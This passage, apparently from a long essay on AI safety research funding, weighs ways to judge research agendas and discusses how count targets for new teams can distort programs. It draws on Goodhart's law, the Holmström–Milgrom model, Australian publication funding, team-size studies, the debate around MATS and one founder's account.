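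On three of the seven behaviors, no human idea scored above zero, so relevant experience, which a panel would normally reward, wasn't enough to produce an idea that worked the first time. The ideas may still have had value, since the scoring was strict and the researchers had no chance to run an experiment and revise.

AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same seven problems and beat the best human idea on each, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. The agents could learn from each attempt, and their result is the best of roughly 150 methods, so it includes some luck.

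In another test, they started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which they take as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the experiment left out a large part of a research lead's work, because people had already chosen which behaviors to study, decided why they mattered and selected the benchmarks.

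Chen and colleagues also compared novelty ratings with results. When they required agents to propose methods that a language model rated as novel, the winning method for power seeking did much better in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, but the one for sycophancy did worse. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they give no reason to treat a novelty grade as a forecast of success. An organization that repeated the experiment could learn how well its judges predict measured results by having a panel grade all the human ideas first.

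### Why most agendas can't be scored this way

Scoring ideas like this requires people to agree on a benchmark before the research starts, and each attempt has to take little time and computing power. Chen and colleagues could train a model in about 30 minutes on a single processor. Anchor Research wants to watch agents for days or weeks, so even a few attempts would take months. Timaeus is trying to explain how training works, and no benchmark measures whether an explanation is good. An agenda that creates the first test for a new danger can't be scored on that test, although later work may depend on it.

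*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks that are fuzzy and hard to supervise. Results on such tasks can look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. If that is right, experts who graded the finished work could all miss the same errors and give flawed work a high grade.

Even a perfect benchmark score would help estimate only the chance of success, one of the four factors in an agenda's value. Closing half the gap on sycophancy gets the same score as closing half the gap on deception, though a funder may value the two very differently.

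### What a comparison in AI safety would need

It is unclear whether any AI safety program has compared panel scores, uptake and retrospective grades for a single cohort. MATS has some of the data needed, since alumni graded the research plans of its winter 2023/24 scholars. But its published citation total covers the whole program, so it can't be matched to those plans.

To make a useful comparison, the program would need to record every judge's scores before anyone decides whom to fund, and keep the scores of rejected applicants. It would also need to record how much money and help each lead received. It would follow every applicant's work for at least five years and separate passing citations from real use. Two evaluators would then grade the results independently, without seeing the panel's scores or looking up citations.

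Two existing sets of applications might suit this. MATS has advisors' ratings of 87 prospective mentors from its winter 2024–25 selection, including those it turned down, but most of the 87 were probably established researchers, not new leads. The Alignment Project has expert assessments of 101 full proposals, of which it funded 60. Including the other 41 would reduce range restriction, but a team without money will usually produce less, however good its plan was. The fairest comparison would be between proposals just above and just below the cutoff, or between funded teams and rejected teams that found similar funding elsewhere.

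Ten leads are far too few. With ten, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 before it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. About 85 leads would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and even that may be optimistic, because noise in both measures lowers the correlation we observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

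If panel scores and retrospective grades each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between them will appear as only 0.3. A program that found 0.3 might wrongly conclude that its panel and its evaluators valued different things, when most of the disagreement was noise. Having two panels grade the same plans would show how much of the disagreement was noise.

Collecting three measures has a further advantage. If their errors are independent, the three correlations between them are enough to estimate how well each one tracks whatever they have in common. For the panel, the formula is:

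panel's accuracy = √(panel–uptake correlation × panel–grade correlation ÷ uptake–grade correlation)

Suppose panel scores have a correlation of 0.2 with uptake and 0.3 with retrospective grades, and uptake and grades have a correlation of 0.4. The estimated accuracy is then about 0.39 for the panel, 0.52 for uptake and 0.77 for grades. These estimates would be rough, because with 85 leads each correlation could easily be off by 0.1.

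They would also be misleading if the errors weren't independent. If evaluators checked citation counts before grading, grades and uptake would be more strongly correlated, and both would look more accurate than the panel. And if all three measures favor well-known researchers, they agree partly because of reputation.

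## Count targets and the spread of small groups

Comparing panel scores, uptake and retrospective grades takes years, but a program's funders want figures every year, and the number of research leads is the easiest to supply. If funders reward raising that number, the program has a reason to produce more leads and more teams, whether or not the research improves.

### Why a measure loses value once people are rewarded for it

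In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more a social statistic matters in decisions, the more people will try to manipulate it and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was schools that teach to the test.

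At present, starting a research team is some evidence of ability, because a founder usually has to persuade a funder, a co-founder and the first employees. A program with a count target could do much of this for its alumni by finding them co-founders, drafting their applications and paying for their first six months. More people would then become founders, and having founded a team would be weaker evidence of ability, even though nobody had cheated. The program might also urge good researchers to leave teams where they were more useful, which is the kind of distortion Campbell's law describes.

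Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, two economists, published a model of this problem in 1991. In their model, a worker has several tasks, but the employer can measure only some of them. In a simplified version, a program manager divides 40 hours a week between helping alumni start teams (M hours) and helping them improve their agendas (U hours). A funder can count the teams but can't measure the improvement. The manager's reward, including the satisfaction of doing the work well, is:

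reward = 2k√M + 2√U

The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task adds less than the hour before. The number k is how strongly the funder rewards new teams. The manager moves hours from one task to the other until the last hour on each adds the same reward, which happens when M = k²U. Suppose good research needs both kinds of help, so that the program's value is √(M × U):

| Reward for starting teams (k) | Hours on starting teams | Hours on agendas | Value of the program |
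|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 36 | 4 | 12 |

The manager works equally hard in every row, but a stronger reward makes the program worse. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if an important task can't be measured, an employer may do best to pay a flat salary. The employer could also give the two tasks to different people, so that time spent on one no longer reduces the time available for the other.

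The result depends on the competition between starting new teams and discussing agendas in depth. If in-depth discussion is also the best way to start a team, rewarding new teams could improve the agendas too.

### Ten teams of two or two teams of ten

Suppose a budget pays for 20 people, and each team loses half of one person's time to accounts, hiring and fundraising. Ten teams of two would have the equivalent of 15 full-time researchers left, while two teams of ten would have 19.

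| Assumption | Value of ten teams of two | Value of two teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every researcher produces 1 unit | 15 | 19 |
| Researchers in large teams produce only 0.6 each | 15 | 11.4 |
| Half of the small teams repeat other teams' work | 7.5 | 19 |
| The question needs at least eight people | 0 | 19 |

The small teams are the better choice if coordination makes researchers in large teams less than about 79% as productive as those in small ones. But a count target favors the small teams by ten to two in every row, including the row where they produce nothing. Counting co-founders instead doesn't help, because if every team has two, the count is 20 to 4, which is the same ratio.

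A count target also rewards splitting up an existing team. If a team of ten registers as five pairs, the count rises from one to five, and administration takes up two and a half people's time instead of half of one person's.

### Publication counts in Australia

Australia's federal government added publications to its university funding formula in 1995, and between then and 2000 each new paper was worth $761 to $1,061, according to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*. Butler (2003), in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*, notes that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had "earned" it. Some researchers therefore had a direct financial reason to publish more papers.

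In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler reported that Australia's share of the papers in a major citation database had risen by 25% in a decade. Over part of that period, its citation impact fell from sixth among 11 developed countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993, and the gap to ninth place kept widening. She blamed a growing culture of evaluation, in which universities received large sums based on how many publications they produced, with little attention to quality.

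The 1995 formula can't fully explain Australia's decline, because the country had already dropped to tenth place two years earlier. Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science*, which covers an earlier report by Butler, dates the decline to the second half of the 1980s. During the 1990s, the citation rate rose in line with publications but didn't make up the loss. Universities may have felt pressure to publish before 1995, but if so, the formula was at most a later part of the cause.

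Other researchers later redid Butler's analysis with longer time series and rejected her main conclusion. They found that the quality of Australian research had risen along with its share of publications, and argued that if this kind of funding affects quality at all, the effect is positive. Their result doesn't prove that the formula helped either, because the government applied it to every Australian university at once, which left no comparison group.

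Norway also pays universities for publications but takes their quality into account. A study that compared the two countries concluded that the Norwegian model had worked better, but the reply *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* argues that the study's own evidence contradicts this. So it isn't settled that weighting a count by quality leads to better research.

Butler and her critics agree that Australia's share of publications went up. It is reasonable to expect that training programs would likewise produce more teams if funders paid for them. The fall in quality is a much weaker precedent. A count target could be more harmful for teams than for papers, because a founder can register a company in a day without the peer review a paper must pass before it counts, and a weak team can occupy several people for years rather than the few months wasted on a weak paper. It could also be less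 harmful, because most new teams need a funder who has looked at their plan, whereas the Australian government didn't read each paper before paying for it.

### Whether small teams do more original research

A target that multiplied small teams might do some good if small teams were better at finding new directions. The best-known evidence for this is a study of more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, which *Nature* published in 2019. In the preprint, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, measured whether later work cites a paper alone or together with the paper's own references:

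disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. If A is 60 and B and C are 20 each, disruption is 0.4. A score of 1 means the paper completely replaced the work it built on, and a score of −1 means that later authors always cited it alongside that work.

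Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but their papers were 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive 5%. About two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author and accounted for the papers' content, so different people choosing different team sizes can't fully explain the pattern.

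AI safety may be an exception, because the pattern didn't hold consistently in engineering and computing. Researchers in those fields publish mostly at conferences, which the database left out. The pattern also seems to depend on funding. Among papers that acknowledged support from several large government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Cautious reviewers may have rejected the boldest proposals, or the teams may have felt bound to the plans they had submitted. Either way, a funder can't assume that the small teams it pays for will resemble unfunded ones.

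Critics of the 2019 study found that larger teams were more disruptive after accounting for the number of references and citations. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced that result but traced it to the critics' decision to count only five years of citations. In papers with 20 or 25 years of citations, small teams were again more disruptive. The relationship reversed at about ten years, which Lin and colleagues attribute to small teams' work taking longer to be recognized. Lingfei Wu also led the 2019 study.

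In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) challenge the measure itself. They examined 47 million papers and found that larger teams cite more references. A longer list gives later authors more chances to cite one of the references along with the paper, which moves those later papers from A to B and lowers the score. They then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as long as those of solo authors. After this change, disruption rose with team size, even when they counted 30 years of citations, so slow recognition can't be the whole explanation.

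This correction may go too far. Deleting a reference can make a later paper that cited it look as if it had bypassed the earlier work, and the procedure deletes more references from larger teams. Huang and Xie say they use it to diagnose the measure, not to show that team size causes disruption. They also propose a second measure, which calculates disruption for one reference at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It also distinguishes breakthroughs from ordinary papers much better. Given a paper from a set of recognized breakthroughs, such as Nobel Prize papers, and an ordinary paper, the new measure ranks the breakthrough higher 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the set, compared with 26% to 79% for the standard measure.

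But the new measure may partly track popularity. Suppose 300 papers cite a reference without citing the focal paper, and a tenth of the papers that cite the focal paper also cite that reference. A focal paper with 1,000 citations would score 0.62 on that reference and one with 10 citations would score 0.03, even though the same share of citing papers skipped the reference in both cases. Prize-winning papers and papers by large teams usually have many citations.

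It is therefore unclear whether small teams are more disruptive. These studies also count authors on a paper, not employees in an organization. Two people at a large AI company can write a paper together, and a founder with one employee can have ten outside co-authors. A count target rewards separate organizations, but none of the three studies measures whether separate organizations do better research.

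Studies of how funders divide their money are a little more relevant. In 2013, Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie compared Canadian researchers in three disciplines and found that those with larger grants had more impact in total but less per dollar, which supports spreading money among more researchers. But these researchers already had jobs at universities, which provided offices, payroll and students. A grant that also has to pay for a new organization buys less research, so we can't infer from the Canadian result whether ten new nonprofits would do better than two.

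### The debate over founding AI safety organizations

In September 2023, a few months after Apollo Research started, its chief executive argued that AI safety needed more organizations. Apollo had many more suitable candidates than places, and he guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as much talent as it could employ. Since many of these people would otherwise do no safety work, he thought little would be lost if half of the new organizations failed. He also thought a new team didn't need a great agenda and could spend its first year replicating or extending other people's work. He admitted that he was biased and that most people should normally join an existing organization.

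His argument is a stronger case for more jobs than for more agendas. One reader objected that the advice left out time spent understanding the problem and forming new approaches. Teams that spend a year extending familiar work would count fully toward the target from their first day, and many of them would probably choose topics that are already crowded. That may be acceptable if the goal is to train new leads, but a program that wants new agendas would have to wait to see who develops one.

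A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, one of the field's largest funders, replied that people who started an organization wouldn't necessarily find it easy to get money there. She was the only person at the funder who worked mainly on technical safety grants. Seed funding for new organizations, particularly those with younger founders, had often led to complications that academic and career grants didn't. In 2023 the funder therefore had a higher bar for paying somebody to start an organization than for supporting the same person's training, which made it harder to found small groups.

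The head of a nonprofit with two staff argued against small organizations in the wider effective altruism community, which overlaps with AI safety. A large organization can move people to an urgent project within days, but someone at a small one usually has to resign and apply elsewhere, which can take two to six months or more. He had himself spent months dealing with accountants and payments. Small nonprofits answer to part-time boards instead of trained managers, and they are hard to close. Funders tell a failing group to try elsewhere, so it may survive for months on small grants after losing most of its staff.

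He did accept one argument for many small groups, that a funder can start a lot of them and expand the best. But the funder would have to announce this plan and quickly stop paying for the rest, and he didn't think funders did that. A reader added that founders work harder because the organization is theirs. He replied that he could imagine being just as motivated in a larger organization that gave him enough freedom.

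Kidd returned to the subject in November 2025 with *AI safety undervalues founders*. He argued that researchers have higher status and better pay than founders, and that funders had sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new groups. He wanted the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At MATS, the number of people going into safety work was growing by only 25% a year, which would make it about six times larger in eight years. He asked funders to invite applications specifically from new organizations. Kidd called the post mostly "hot takes" and disclosed his interest as a founder.

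Several readers agreed that the field needs good founders but doubted that encouraging beginners would produce them. One thought people should usually get experience first, because founders must constantly make judgments without a mentor or clear feedback. This reader expected most attempts to start new interpretability organizations to fail, and could hardly name a successful group without a very experienced co-founder. Another asked whether Apollo had one when it started. If it didn't, Apollo is an exception, but one success can't show how often inexperienced founders succeed.

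Another reader thought that founding an organization is valuable when it does work nobody else is doing, and that a fifth evaluation company or a fourth interpretability laboratory adds little. This argument is about the marginal share in the four-factor formula, but it applies better to questions than to types of company. A fifth evaluation company could test for a danger that the first four ignore, and the reader agreed that new kinds of evaluations are valuable. The same reader worried that incubators and rounds of feedback on a pitch lead people toward familiar ideas.

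A supporter of Kidd's view could respond to the concern about experience by arguing that a founder's contribution is easy to underestimate. An existing organization that loses a good candidate hires the next one, but a new organization might not exist without its founder. The founder's marginal value is therefore large if the agenda is new and small if several other teams would have done the same work.

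### The dispute over selection at MATS

Kidd also argued that the field could grow without losing quality, because programs can keep their standards high. In the comments on the post, he said the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. A critic with grantmaking experience was astonished, and said the typical participant had clearly become weaker over the last few cohorts. The critic also said half the people finishing the program couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd disagreed.

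He answered that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). It accepted all prospective mentors in 2022 but only 27% for the winter 2026 program. He said that coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had also improved, though he had no charts ready.

A falling acceptance rate doesn't show that the accepted people are better, because it also falls when more weak candidates apply. Suppose 40 of a program's 1,400 applicants are strong, and it accepts half of the strong ones and 3% of the rest. It would accept about 61 people, or 4.3%, and two-thirds of them would be weak. The critic expected this kind of pressure. By Goodhart's law, the signals a program relies on become less informative as it becomes more prestigious and more people learn how to look like good candidates.

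Mentors' ratings are better evidence, but MATS has changed its mentors too. The critic suspected that more mentors now want machine learning skill, so ratings could rise while participants' understanding of the risk declined. Kidd partly confirmed this. He described a shift from theoretical to empirical research and expected current fellows to spend more time on experiments and less on strategy, which he considers an improvement. A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had gone down slightly, but remembered more very weak participants in the fourth. They had also met some later participants who seemed never to have thought much about extinction risk, though most were very concerned about it.

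Kidd said that the share of strong Connectors, the people who define new agendas, seemed to have fallen, while their number had generally grown along with the program. That is a success by a count target, but whether it is a success overall depends on what happened to the other participants and what else their mentors could have done with the time.

The two sides disagree partly about what quality means, and more data on coding scores won't settle that. MATS could settle the rest of the disagreement by having the same judges grade anonymous work from old and new cohorts, with separate grades for technical skill and for understanding of the risk.

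### Coordinal, one team's account

The two companies on Catalyze Impact's list that planned to automate safety research, Ronak Mehta's and Jacques Thibodeau's, merged in early 2025 to form Coordinal. The merger probably helped reduce duplication, but it also lowered the number of organizations by one.

Mehta described what happened next in a May 2026 account. He had come through MATS and then Catalyze, at a time when people in the field were talking about the need for more founders. He had already split from one co-founder before joining Thibodeau. The two spent much of the first half of 2025 on grant applications, with little success, and then raised $125,000 from an investor. They separated in October. Mehta started again with another co-founder in November, and the two of them separated in late January 2026.

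Mehta then worked alone on two goals. One was to get high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. His average normalized score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, for about $30,000 in computing costs. The other was to build an application that any researcher could use. A friend he showed it to couldn't work out the interface, and Mehta decided to stop unless he found funding. He asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million, and in April it declined, saying he had too little research experience.

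Mehta thinks he was trying to do three jobs at once, and that small grants can do harm by keeping a project going without paying for the work. AI companies also kept releasing tools similar to his. He says independent funding and a loose affiliation might have been better than an organization. Still, he did learn a lot and build a working system.

Mehta's account illustrates how poorly a count of organizations can track research progress. The count was two when the companies were separate and one after they merged, and it would now be zero if it included only active organizations. Mehta reports that his best technical results came in the last few months, when he was alone and running out of money. This is one founder's view of his own project, and somebody else might have succeeded with the same plan. His account also isn't evidence that a count target led him to found anything.

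### What is shown and what is feared

Publishing a count is different from having a count target. MATS advertises how many of its alumni have founded something, but its funding may not depend on that number. Constellation's planned number of founding teams per cohort is closer to a target, although it may only reflect how many teams the residency can support. Catalyze Impact's pilot had a goal for the share of its organizations that would raise a large sum. A program can meet a goal like that by starting fewer teams and choosing them more carefully, so the goal doesn't reward starting more teams for its own sake. Private grant agreements may contain stricter targets.

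The claim that count targets are filling AI safety with small groups therefore rests on an economic model and an analogy with Australian universities. Kidd counted about 150 organizations that promote AI safety, but growth in their number has other likely causes. Funders have much more money than in 2023, and more people want to enter the field than existing groups can hire. Kidd and the grantmaker also describe pressures against founding new groups. If those pressures are still strong, a modest reward for new teams might correct an existing imbalance.

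A funder could test the claim by tracking programs before and after they adopt a count target and comparing them with programs that never adopt one. If the claim is right, programs that adopt a target should then produce smaller teams that overlap more with existing work and close sooner. A rise in the number of teams would not support the claim on its own, because the target is meant to increase that number.

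### Testing possible remedies

A funder that wants to keep a count could include only teams that last at least two years. This would exclude organizations that exist only on paper, but it would also give programs a reason to keep failing teams running, which is already a problem with small nonprofits. Mehta's decision to stop would count against the programs that trained him, although continuing would probably have been worse. A fairer rule would give partial credit to a team that closes and publishes what it learned.

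Survival rules also work badly when teams merge. A simple rule could count Timaeus as gone when it became part of Resolution. The funder could let a program keep its credit after a merger, so that nobody stays separate just to protect a number. But then two friends could start two organizations, merge them a month later and earn two credits for one team. To prevent this, the funder could give credit after a merger only for each person who still directs a distinct agenda.

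Counting research leads inside existing organizations would remove most of the reward for splitting up. In the earlier example, suppose each team of ten contains five pairs, and each pair has a lead who chooses its direction. The count is ten whether or not the pairs are separate organizations, and the larger teams save four people's time on administration. An alumnus who leads a group at Anthropic would count as much as one who starts a nonprofit. But a company could call half its staff leads to raise its count, so the funder would have to ask who actually chose each project and who could have stopped it.

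Audits can catch programs that overstate their number of research leads. Suppose a program claims 60 leads, and 12 of them don't direct any research. An auditor who checks 15 leads at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one false claim. The program shouldn't know in advance which leads the auditor will check, and the auditor should talk to other members of each team as well as the lead.

A random audit is much less useful for estimating the value of the leads' research than for checking the count. If 3 of the 60 leads account for most of the value, a random sample of 15 has a 41% chance of missing all three. The auditor could reduce this risk by also reading the few agendas that the program considers its best. Recording those grades separately from the random sample would let a funder look for exceptional work without the program's own picks skewing the average.
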